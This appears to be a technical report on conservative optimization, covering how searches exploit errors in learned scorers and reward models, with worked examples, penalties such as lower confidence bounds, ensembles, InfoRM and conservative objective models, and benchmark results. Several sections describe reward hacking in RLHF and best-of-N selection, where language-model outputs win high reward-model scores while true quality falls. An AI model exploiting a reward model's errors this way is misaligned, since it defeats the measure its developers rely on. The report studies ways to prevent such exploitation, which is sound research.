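# Conservative optimization: keeping search within the training data of a learned scorer

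## How search exploits a learned scorer

Conservative optimization is a family of methods for choosing well using a predictive model that is reliable for only some of the options. People build such models when the quantity they care about is expensive to measure. Testing a protein takes laboratory work, testing a robot design means building the robot, and no company can pay people to rate every reply its chatbot might give. A model fitted to past measurements makes predictions quickly, so a computer can search millions of options for the one with the highest prediction. The model is often badly wrong about that option. Conservative methods try to prevent this by lowering the predictions for unfamiliar options or by keeping the search close to familiar ones.

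In this report, a *scorer* is a model trained on data to predict the value of a candidate. Engineers call it a surrogate, language-model researchers call it a reward model, and others call it a proxy. A *candidate* is anything the search may choose, such as a molecule, an action, an image or a plan. The *true objective* is the quantity the designer wants to be high, which the scorer only estimates.

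### Optimizing from a fixed dataset

The problem is at its purest when nobody can take new measurements during the search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the standard set-up. A designer holds a fixed dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is a candidate and y is its measured value f(x), with f the true objective. The designer fits a scorer f̂, usually a neural network, by minimizing the average squared gap between f̂(x) and y over the dataset. The search then starts from a candidate in the dataset and climbs. At each step it computes the gradient of the scorer, which is the direction of change that raises the prediction fastest, and moves the candidate a little way along it:

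x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇f̂(x(t)), with η the step size.

The search returns its last candidate after a set number of steps, and no one measures f until then. Other searches generate candidates with an evolutionary algorithm, or score a long list and keep the highest-scoring candidates. None of these methods measures the true objective between fitting the scorer and the final test, so no new measurement can reveal an error in the scorer in time to correct it.

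Balkanski and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that one can always return the best candidate already in the dataset. A search is worth running only if it finds a better one, which requires looking outside the dataset. How far it can safely go depends on the *support* of the training data. Formally, this is the region where the training distribution has positive probability. In practice, people mean the region that the data represent well enough to learn from, which is hard to determine for candidates with many dimensions. A candidate is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the training data under a stated representation and measure of similarity. *Regret* is the true value of the best available choice minus the true value of the choice made.

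### The optimizer's curse

A search that picks the highest-scoring option overestimates its value on average, even when the scorer has no systematic bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, a decision maker compares three alternatives whose true values are all zero, using independent estimates whose errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker who picks it overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With ten alternatives, the average overestimate is 1.54.

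*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. Let *a* be the alternative with the highest estimate and *b* the one that is truly best. The estimate of *a* minus the true value of *a* is at least the estimate of *a* minus the true value of *b*, because *b* is truly best. That second difference is at least the estimate of *b* minus the true value of *b*, because *a* has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so this last difference averages zero, and the estimate of *a* is therefore on average at least its true value.

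The curse is weaker when the true values lie far apart, because errors then seldom change which alternative ranks first. The original paper overstated how quickly the curse weakens as the values spread out. It gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised to 0.54. Shared errors also weaken the curse, since an error that raises every estimate equally does not favour any of them. A learned scorer tends to make similar errors on similar candidates, so the curse is weaker in a search among near-copies than in a search among very different candidates.

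Ma and Zhao prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) that if a scorer's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of scale σ, the expected overestimate for the top-scoring of N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N). They also prove that the overestimate grows at this rate for some scorers. The number of candidates therefore matters less than the size of the errors. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the bound by about 41 percent, while tripling σ triples it. This dependence on σ becomes dangerous when σ is small for some candidates and large for others.

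### A worked example

Suppose a search can choose from two groups of 1,000 candidates each. Group A's candidates resemble the training data, and the scorer's errors on them are small. Group B's candidates are unfamiliar and worse on average, and the scorer's errors on them are thirty times as large. All the distributions are normal.

| | Group A (familiar) | Group B (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| True values: mean, standard deviation | 0, 1 | −2, 1 |
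| Standard deviation of scorer errors | 0.1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.005 | 3.16 |
| Best score | about 3.3 | about 8.2 |
| True value of the candidate with that score | about 3.2 | about −1.0 |

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score in group B is about −2 + 3.24 × 3.16, or 8.2. On average, the fraction of a top candidate's lead over its group's mean that is real equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. That share is 1/1.01 in group A, so nearly all of the winner's lead is real, but only 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, in group B. The top candidate in B scores 10.2 points above its group's mean, of which about 1.0 is real, so its true value is about −1.0. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same rule to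 language-model systems that test changes to themselves, and identifies it with the breeder's equation, which predicts the gain from selecting on a noisily measured trait.

A search over both groups returns the candidate from B. The scorer gives it 8.2, but its true value is −1.0, which is worse than an average member of group A, and the regret is about 4.2. Even if B had only thirteen unfamiliar candidates instead of a thousand, its best score would on average exceed the best score among the thousand in A.

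If the designer knew the mean and the error size of each group, they could correct the scores by pulling each one toward its group's mean by the right fraction. The two winners would then score 3.2 and −1.0, which puts them in the correct order. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, which is a fair objection for group B because the dataset has no members of B from which to estimate them.

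Real scorers resemble the example because of how people fit them. The training loss contains only terms for candidates in the dataset, so two networks with the same loss can disagree widely elsewhere. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Fu and Levine (2021) observe that fitting does little to constrain predictions outside the training set. Trabucco and colleagues add that where valid candidates form a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space, most directions lead off the sheet, and a gradient step follows whichever direction the scorer overrates.

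### What average accuracy fails to show

In the example, a test on held-out members of group A would find an R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) of 0.99, but it would not measure the scorer's accuracy on group B. Ma and Zhao show that for any R² below 1, there is a scorer at least that accurate whose top pick is the worst candidate available. They also fitted 432 scorers to three tasks for which they knew every true value. On two smooth tuning problems, R² was a fair guide to regret, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. On a benchmark of neural-network designs, the correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.38. In a separate test, they ran a search using a scorer trained only on the worse half of the candidates. The scorer predicted a value of 0.43 for the search's pick, but the true value was 0.34, and the regret was 38 percent of the objective's whole range.

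*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of impossibility results. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows such a function can minimize it efficiently, and a learner can predict its values well on average from a modest number of samples. Yet no algorithm can reliably get much closer than 1/2 to the minimum value from any reasonable number of samples, whatever distribution they come from. The minimum depends on how the function divides up its variables, and the samples reveal most of that division but not the part that determines the minimum. The theorem covers every algorithm, so being conservative cannot make up for information missing from the data. Qian and colleagues also prove, for several kinds of problem, that a scorer need only be accurate along the path the search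 takes, which suggests keeping the search where the scorer is accurate.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested searches that use a learned model to predict an aircraft wing's ratio of lift to drag. The model takes about a second per wing, while a fluid simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. The model's training data contained only wings for which the simulation had worked. One optimizer made 4,096 predictions without feedback from the simulator, then submitted its 32 highest-scoring wings. Over ten runs at each of three lift settings, the share of submitted wings that produced a valid result was 0, 26 and 37 percent.

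The wings with missing results might still be able to fly, since some simulations ran out of time and a different meshing procedure might have handled others. At the middle setting, four of the search's ten runs still ended with a valid wing, and those four were as good as any other method's. But the predictions were no practical help in identifying which wings would fail. Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict failure, which did moderately well on the original dataset but, at the lowest lift setting, did no better than chance on the wings that the searches proposed.

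### Exploitation, overfitting and errors inside the data

*Exploitation* occurs when search raises the score through the scorer's errors while the true objective stalls or falls. Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, call the resulting candidates adversarially optimized inputs, though there is no adversary other than the search. An overestimate alone is not exploitation, since the winner in group A is slightly overrated but still close to the best candidate. In language-model training, the candidates are replies, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a model that drifts far from its starting point may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Researchers have measured true quality rising and then falling as that drift grows.

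Exploitation is different from overfitting, though people sometimes confuse them. An overfitted scorer has memorized its training examples and predicts badly on fresh ones from the same source, so a held-out test reveals the fault and more data of the same kind reduces it. The scorer in the example passes that test, and training it on more members of group A would barely change its errors on group B. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, instead attributes overfitting to a model that fails to generalize despite a sound metric, and over-optimization to a metric that was never quite right. This distinction fits reward models, whose labels are imperfect human judgments, better than it fits wing design, where the labels are the quantity the designer asked for and the scorer goes wrong only where it has no labels. The two faults are still related, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes,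 because choosing a candidate that maximizes a noisy estimate is much like choosing a model parameter that fits noisy data.

Conservative methods address error that grows with distance from the training data, but they don't specifically address error within the data, which Lambert's examples also show. A reward model may give high scores to long, confident, unhelpful replies. If its training data contain many such replies that raters liked, staying near the data keeps the search among them. Similarly, if the scorer in the example gives 100 members of group A an undeserved bonus of 2 points, a search that never leaves group A picks one of them, with a score of about 4.5 and a true value of about 2.5, and misses the candidate with a true value of 3.2.

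### Changing the score or restricting the search

According to *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025), most methods either adjust the scorer's predictions on unfamiliar candidates or change the search so that it avoids regions where the predictions are unreliable. In the example, lowering every score in group B by 5 points is just enough to make the search choose group A. Barring the search from group B has the same effect. The two methods differ when a prediction is extreme. A candidate in B with a score of 15 would still win after a 5-point penalty, but a ban would exclude it. There are also intermediate methods. In a single WingBench run, a language-model agent found that the predictions were too optimistic and added a penalty for distance from the source data. Its simulated result rose slightly, from 33.15 to 33.40, and then stopped improving.

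Any such method should be judged on both the exploitation it prevents and the true improvement it gives up. In the example, staying in group A prevents a loss of about 4.2 points and gives up no true improvement. If the true values in group B averaged 3 instead of −2, the unrestricted search would still pick a candidate with an inflated score of about 13.2, but that candidate's true value would be about 4.0. The cautious search would still return a candidate worth 3.2, giving up 0.8. The training data contain only group A, so they are identical in both cases and the designer cannot use them to determine which case holds. That requires outside knowledge of group B or a few measurements there.

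## Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the score

The simplest correction is to subtract from the score f̂(x) an amount u(x) that is large wherever the scorer may be far off. The search then returns the candidate x̂ that maximizes f̂(x) − u(x). When u is a multiple of the scorer's estimated uncertainty, this difference is called a *lower confidence bound*. Choosing candidates by a low estimate like this is called *pessimism*. The relevant uncertainty is *epistemic*: it comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more.

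Suppose that u really does limit the error, so that |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ u(x) for every candidate, and let x* be the candidate with the highest true value. Then:

1. f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − u(x̂), because the error at x̂ is at most u(x̂).
2. f̂(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*) − u(x*), because x̂ maximizes f̂ − u.
3. f̂(x*) − u(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2u(x*), because the error at x* is at most u(x*).
4. Therefore the regret, f(x*) − f(x̂), is at most 2u(x*).

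This bound on the regret depends only on the scorer's uncertainty about the best candidate, x*. The scorer can be very wrong about other candidates without affecting the bound, provided that u is large there too. For a search that maximizes f̂ alone, the same steps give a regret of at most u(x*) + u(x̂), and such a search tends to choose an x̂ where u is large.

The proof also works with any other candidate in place of x*, so the rule returns a candidate worth at least f(x) − 2u(x) for every x. If the best design is strange but a familiar one is nearly as good, the rule is still guaranteed to return a decent design. Pessimistic value iteration, a reinforcement learning method, applies the same idea at each step of a sequence of decisions.

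The guarantee fails if u is too small. If the error at x exceeds u(x) by e(x), the bound becomes 2u(x*) + e(x*) + e(x̂). The search can then exploit errors in u as well as in f̂, because it favours candidates that the scorer overrates and whose estimated uncertainty is too low.

### The two groups again

In the earlier example, the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the familiar group A and 3 in the unfamiliar group B. The best scores are about 3.3 in A and 8.2 in B. If u is one standard deviation, these fall to 3.2 and 5.2, and the search still wrongly chooses B. If u is two standard deviations, they fall to 3.1 and 2.2, and the search correctly chooses A. The search switches from B to A when u is about 1.7 standard deviations.

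For the theorem to apply, u must exceed the error for all 2,000 candidates. A multiple of 4.5 achieves this with at least 98 percent probability and makes u 0.45 in A and 13.5 in B. The best candidate is in A, so the theorem limits the regret to 0.9. The actual regret is much smaller, about 0.02 on average.

In the previous section's other version, group B's true values average 3 instead of −2. The best candidate in B has a true value of about 6.2, but the theorem guarantees only that the regret will be below 27. With a multiple of 4.5, the search picks from A, for a regret of about 3.0. With a multiple of 2, it picks the candidate in B whose score is 13.2 and whose true value is about 4.0. The smaller multiple chooses the better group in both versions, even though about one candidate in twenty has an error larger than u. Requiring a guarantee for every candidate can make the penalty much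 larger than a good choice needs.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

The example assumes that the designer knows how large the errors are in each group. In practice, the designer has to estimate u, and the oldest tool for this is the *Gaussian process*. This model treats the true objective as a random function and assumes a covariance k(x, x′) between its values at any two candidates. After the model has seen the data, its variance at x is

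σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the data points, K holds the covariances among the data points, and τ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The measured values appear nowhere in this formula. The variance depends on where the data lie and on the assumed covariance, so a wrong assumption about smoothness makes it wrong everywhere.

For example, suppose the function has been measured exactly at one point. Its variance is 1, and its covariance falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where a larger ℓ means a smoother function. The remaining variance at distance d from the measurement is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). At a distance of 1, the standard deviation is 0.80 if ℓ is 1, but only 0.10 if ℓ is 10. If the true ℓ is 1, a designer who assumes it is 10 will use a penalty about eight times too small. People usually fit ℓ to the data, but the data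 may contain little information about how smooth the function is elsewhere.

An *ensemble* is a set of scorers trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. The designer uses either their mean minus a multiple of their spread or the lowest of their scores. Researchers have tested this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write replies that a reward model scores highly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, report that Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and found that the latter two, which are pessimistic, reduced exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, reached similar conclusions but noted that the members of an ensemble can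 fail in the same way.

Shared errors are a serious problem because disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between scorers. Suppose that five scorers each have an error variance of 9 in group B, as before, but that 8 of the 9 units come from an error they all share. The standard deviation of their disagreement is then only 1. The best average score in B is about 7.8, and subtracting twice the disagreement leaves 5.8, far above anything in A, so the search returns a candidate whose true value is about −0.9. Taking the minimum of the five scores would help even less, since on average it is only 1.2 below their mean.

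Scorers in an ensemble share errors because they usually have the same training data and architecture, and often the same pretrained network. If raters tended to prefer long replies, every scorer will learn to overrate length. Wrong labels also cause shared errors, since every scorer learns from them.

### One formula for several ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three ensemble rules from a single formula. They replace a reply's single score with a distribution p of possible scores, such as those of an ensemble's members. They then imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low scores. The adversary pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the shifted distribution Q departs from p. The effective score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

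r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

A larger β penalizes shifts more heavily, so the result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

Suppose eight of ten scorers give a reply a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

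| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The two columns agree when β is large. When β is small, the variance rule gives a score well below −2, although no member of the ensemble scored the reply that low. The exact formula never gives a score below the lowest member's, so it cannot correct an error that every member makes.

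The formula is pessimistic because its derivation assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that averages over the possible rewards, which reverses the sign of the uncertainty term. For a normal distribution, the effective score becomes μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises it. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't settle whether a designer should be pessimistic. The reason for pessimism has to be that search tends to find overrated candidates.

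The paper gives a theoretical argument and notes two practical obstacles. First, with five ensemble members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of the variance itself, so a search over many replies will favour some on which the members agree by chance. Second, reward models usually learn from pairs of replies labelled only with the winner. A reply that 51 percent of people would prefer gets the same label as one that 99 percent would prefer, which makes the model's confidence less reliable.

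One comparison suggests that none of the three rules is best in general. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with ensembles and with their own reward model, InfoRM, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. On helpfulness prompts, they compared each rule with InfoRM. With Llama2-7B, the model trained with InfoRM beat the one trained with the minimum rule 44.0 percent of the time and the one trained with the mean 49.2 percent, so the minimum did better. With Mistral-7B the mean did better, losing to InfoRM 40.3 percent of the time while the minimum lost 55.5 percent. All the ensembles did better against InfoRM than a single ordinary reward model did. On harmlessness prompts, however, a single reward model combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model did better than any of the ensembles.

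### Distance from familiar candidates

Another approach is to make the uncertainty estimate u grow with a candidate's distance from the scorer's training examples. The result depends on which features the distance uses. If a bad reply differs from good training examples only in ways those features leave out, its distance will be small no matter how wrong its score is.

Miao and colleagues try to obtain suitable features by limiting what the reward model can retain. InfoRM compresses each reply into a code. Its training encourages codes that predict which reply people prefer, and penalizes information in the code that doesn't help with this. The method then takes replies from the starting model, before reinforcement learning, and computes the mean m and covariance Σ of their codes. For a new reply with code s, the penalty is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

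D(s) = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)).

This distance divides the shift in each direction by the standard deviation of ordinary replies in that direction. A shift of 1 therefore counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1 and as 0.5 where it is 2.

GPT-4 labelled replies as exploitative if they were, for example, needlessly cautious, off the point or repetitive. These replies had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others. Straight-line distances and angles between the same codes did not clearly separate the two groups. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation. A distance penalty that works with InfoRM's codes may therefore fail with another reward model's features.

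With Llama2-7B, adding the distance penalty to InfoRM won 39.2 percent of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 16.3 percent, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible exploitation, adding the penalty won 28.2 percent and lost 24.2 percent. GPT-4 both labelled the exploitative replies and judged the comparisons, so a bias in its judgments could have affected both findings.

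*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) incorporates distance from the training data into the training of a scorer for physical and biological designs. The method, SPADE, predicts a distribution of values for each design using a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples in small steps. The search draws 256 values for each design and maximizes their mean minus their standard deviation. Fitting such a model to the data alone does not make the spread widen for unfamiliar designs. The scorer can learn that similar designs have similar values and still predict a narrow range for a design unlike any in the data.

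SPADE therefore adds a training penalty that uses d, the logarithm of the distance to the tenth-nearest design in the dataset. The penalty applies when the predicted mean exceeds the neighbours' average value by more than 0.02d, or when the standard deviation is below 0.02 + 0.005d. The published penalty has two weaknesses. Training computes it only on designs in the dataset, so it affects unfamiliar designs only through how the network generalizes. It also lets the mean exceed the neighbours' average by more as distance grows, whereas the paper's theoretical argument subtracts 0.02d from the mean.

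SPADE still did well on six design tasks, with an average rank of 2.8 among 24 methods, compared with 13.0 for a scorer that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of its network. Removing the distance term lowered the best result only modestly, from 0.978 to 0.952 on one robot-design task and from 0.546 to 0.538 on superconductors, on a scale where 1 is the best value in the full dataset. On two tasks, Yang and colleagues also replaced the lower confidence bound with other rules, including expected improvement, which in its usual form favours uncertain candidates. Results varied by only about 3 percent across the rules. Subtracting the spread seems to explain little of SPADE's advantage, and better predictions of the mean may explain more.

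### Prediction error on learned features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty by testing how well a second network predicts the reward model's internal features. They study *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. They use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, with N up to 512.

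The second network, called the predictor, learns to reproduce the output of an intermediate layer of the reward model. It trains on the language model's own answers to questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and these answers need no labels for correctness. For a new answer, u is the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones. The predictor should do well on answers like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning had earlier used such errors to reward agents for exploring new situations, whereas this method subtracts them from the score.

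Yu and colleagues tested the method on new GSM8K questions, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They used the predictor trained on GSM8K for all three. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
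| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the decline and raises the highest accuracy. But using the penalty alone, which means picking the answer with the most predictable features, reaches 80.3 percent accuracy at N = 512. Including the reward model's score adds only 0.8 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that familiar answers tend to be correct than that the penalty corrects the reward model's score.

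Part of this gain comes from answer format. The prompt included an instruction to put the final number after a row of hash marks. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, incorrect and not in this format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some lack the required format, and the penalty filters these out. Checking for the hash marks might have achieved some of the same gain.

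On BigBench-Hard, the combination does much worse than the penalty alone, at 11.0 percent against 22.1. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's misleading biases, such as a preference for elaborate answers, which dominate its scores on problems far from its training data. At N = 512, the answers it scored highest were correct only 1.7 percent of the time, so any weight on its score pulled the choice towards bad answers. The uncertainty estimate u was too small on those answers to cancel their high scores, probably because the predictor's errors measure how unusual an answer looks rather than how wrong its score is.

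Format may matter here too. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few possible answers, and random guessing would get more than 1.7 percent of them right. Many of the answers the reward model scored highest therefore probably didn't state a final answer in a form the grader could recognize. In that case, the penalty would have worked largely by favouring answers with a conventional ending, which is useful but is little evidence that it can detect errors in reasoning.

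Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but were worse for selecting answers, with accuracies of 78.4 to 80.2 percent at N = 512, against 81.3 to 82.2 percent for smaller ones. A predictor that generalizes too well has small errors even on unusual answers, so u no longer identifies them. Predicting the features of a random network worked worse still, reaching only 74.9 percent at the best penalty strength. The penalty also had to be fairly strong. On a scale from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone), accuracy was 72.5 percent at 0.2 and 81.0 percent at 0.8.

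The paper also contrasts its method with chi-squared regularization, which limits how far the whole distribution of chosen answers can drift. The paper considers this approach too cautious. Its theoretical argument uses a simplified model in which the true value depends on a few features of an answer, while the reward model also responds to irrelevant ones. Best-of-N selection then loses a fixed share of the best available value, however many answers it samples. With a penalty on the irrelevant features, the regret stays below a constant while the best available value keeps growing, so the share lost falls towards zero.

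The proof follows the same steps as the one above, and its bound also depends on the uncertainty of the best answer. That uncertainty stays constant as N grows because, in this model, the best answer is no more unusual than an average one. Real searches often lack this property. A designer who searches beyond the dataset hopes to find something better than anything in it, and if the best candidates are also the most unusual, u(x*) will be large and the guarantee weak.

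## Training the scorer to give low scores away from the data

The penalties in the previous section correct the scorer's predictions without changing the scorer. A designer can instead train the scorer to give low predictions where a search is likely to go wrong. Trabucco and colleagues do this with *conservative objective models* (COMs), which need no separate estimate of uncertainty. Their method runs the search during training to find candidates whose predicted scores may be too high, then lowers those predictions. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method.

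### The training procedure

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw some candidates from the dataset.
2. From each one, climb the current scorer for 50 gradient steps.
3. Adjust the scorer's weights to lower its predictions at the end points of the climbs and raise them at the data points, while keeping the predictions at the data points close to the measured values.

The scorer changes each time, so the next climbs end somewhere else, and training lowers the predictions there too. The loss is

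L = ½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]),

where E_D is an average over the dataset, E_μ is an average over the end points, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary regression loss. The last term raises predictions on the data, because lowering the end points alone would tend to drag those predictions down as well.

The final search starts from the best candidate in the dataset and climbs for 50 steps, the same number as in training. This keeps the search in the region where training has lowered the scores.

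A suitable α depends on the scale of the objective, so Trabucco and colleagues use a constrained version of the problem. They minimize the regression loss subject to

E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ.

Training then sets α automatically, raising it while the gap exceeds τ and lowering it when the gap is smaller. The measured values are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and τ is set to 0.5 for continuous tasks and 2.0 for discrete ones, such as designing DNA sequences. With τ at 0.5, the end points may score, on average, up to half a standard deviation above the data.

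### A scorer with one free value per candidate

To see the effect of the loss alone, suppose the scorer is a table with a separate adjustable value v for every candidate, and hold α and the end points fixed. For a data point where no climb ends, the loss contains ½(v − y)² − αv, which is smallest at v = y + α. (The paper's pseudocode omits the ½, which would move the minimum to v = y + α/2.) For an end point outside the dataset, the loss contains only a positive multiple of v, so training lowers v without limit. Candidates that are neither data points nor end points keep their initial values.

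This scorer would be useless because it would overrate the data by α, give some unfamiliar candidates a score of minus infinity, and provide no information about the rest. The penalty also lowers an unfamiliar candidate's score whether or not the candidate is good, because the dataset has no measurement of it to counteract the penalty.

A neural network behaves better because it cannot set each prediction independently. For example, suppose the scorer is a straight line, the data points x = 0 and x = 1 have values 0 and 1, and each climb moves 1 unit uphill. The gap between the average scores at the end points and at the data then equals the line's slope. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 1. With τ at 0.5, the slope falls to 0.5, and the line predicts 0.25 and 0.75 at the data points and 1.25 at x = 2, where ordinary regression predicts 2. Scores don't fall without limit because training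 stops lowering the slope once the gap equals τ.

However, the search still climbs in the same direction on the flatter line. Conservative training changes the search's choice only if it lowers scores more in some directions than in others, which depends on how the network generalizes. When a training step lowers one prediction, it also lowers predictions for candidates that the network treats as similar. The net effect on a candidate's score depends on whether the network treats the candidate as more like the end points or more like the data. If it resembles neither, its score hardly changes. A different kind of search, such as an evolutionary algorithm, could therefore still find overrated candidates that gradient ascent never reached during training.

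### What the guarantee covers

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the scorer's average prediction over the end points of the climbs is at most their average true value:

E_μ[f̂(x)] ≤ E_μ[f(x)].

The proof assumes that the true objective and the scorer both change by a limited amount per unit of distance, though the scorer may change considerably faster. It also assumes a network so wide that its predictions change linearly with small changes to its weights, and it adds random noise to the end points. For the design that the final search returns, the bound holds only in expectation and has an extra term that depends on the design's distance from the other end points.

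The table scorer shows why a bound on the average allows individual candidates to be overrated. When climbs can end at data points, the best value for a data point x is

v(x) = y + α(1 − μ(x)/D(x)),

where D(x) is the share of the dataset at x and μ(x) is the share of climbs that end there. Suppose that the dataset is split evenly between candidates A and B, that 80 percent of climbs end at A, and that α is 1. Training then underrates A by 0.6 and overrates B by 0.6. The average over the end points is 0.36 too low, as the guarantee requires. But if A is truly better than B by 1, the scorer now ranks B higher. In real training the climbs would then start to favour B, and the penalty would shift towards it.

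Trabucco and colleagues also write that COMs never overestimate unfamiliar candidates near the data, which is a stronger claim than the one they prove. The proof does not limit regret either, because a scorer that rated every end point extremely low would satisfy the bound and keep the search from leaving the dataset. The lower confidence bound in the previous section limits regret because its penalty is tied to the size of the scorer's error, while the penalty in COMs is not. The theorem also requires a large enough α, but the constrained version picks whatever α keeps the gap at τ, which may be smaller than the theorem requires.

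### One network doing two jobs

*Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* (Beckham and Pal, 2023) shows that training with the penalty is almost the same as a standard way of training a density model, which estimates how common each kind of candidate is. The density model makes a candidate's probability proportional to exp(f̂(x)), and training raises f̂ on the data and lowers it on samples drawn from the model. COMs do this too, except that they get their samples by climbing f̂ without random noise, so the samples collect at its peaks.

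The same number therefore has to both predict a candidate's value and indicate how common it is in the data. These aims conflict when the best candidates are rare. If α is 0, the network is an ordinary scorer. If α is very large, it models the data well but predicts values badly.

Beckham and Pal tested this on a toy problem in which valid points lie on a two-dimensional spiral and the reward increases towards the centre. Even after adding noise to the climbs to vary the samples, they had difficulty finding an α that gave samples both near the centre and on the spiral. They then trained one network to model the data and another to predict the reward, and added the two with an adjustable weight on the reward. With modest weights, the samples moved towards the centre and stayed on the spiral. The toy problem is far simpler than robot design, but the result suggests that a designer may get a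 better trade-off between reward and validity by keeping the two estimates separate.

### Results on seven design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of offline design problems. For most tasks, the training data leave out the better designs. On Ant Morphology, for example, which involves choosing the body shape of a four-legged robot, the training data contain only the worst 40 percent of about 25,000 designs. Each method produces 128 designs, and its result is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight trials.

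COMs averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks. The next best method, plain gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble, averaged 0.852. Roughly half of this lead comes from Hopper Controller, where COMs scored about 1.3 times as high as any other method. A design in that task consists of 5,126 weights for a neural network that makes a simulated robot hop.

On Ant Morphology, plain ascent on a single scorer made good designs much worse. It scored 0.293, while the best design in the dataset scored 0.565. Ensembles helped only a little, reaching 0.445 with the mean of their scores and 0.479 with the minimum. On TF Bind 8, where the aim is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein, plain ascent scored 0.977 and beat the COMs' 0.945. The dataset contains about half of all possible sequences, so a search has less room to stray from the data, and caution may only hinder it.

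The best of 128 designs is a poor guide to the typical one, so the table gives the true value of the median submitted design for six of the tasks.

| Task | Best in dataset | Plain ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty Morphology (robot design) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| UTR (DNA design) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
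| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

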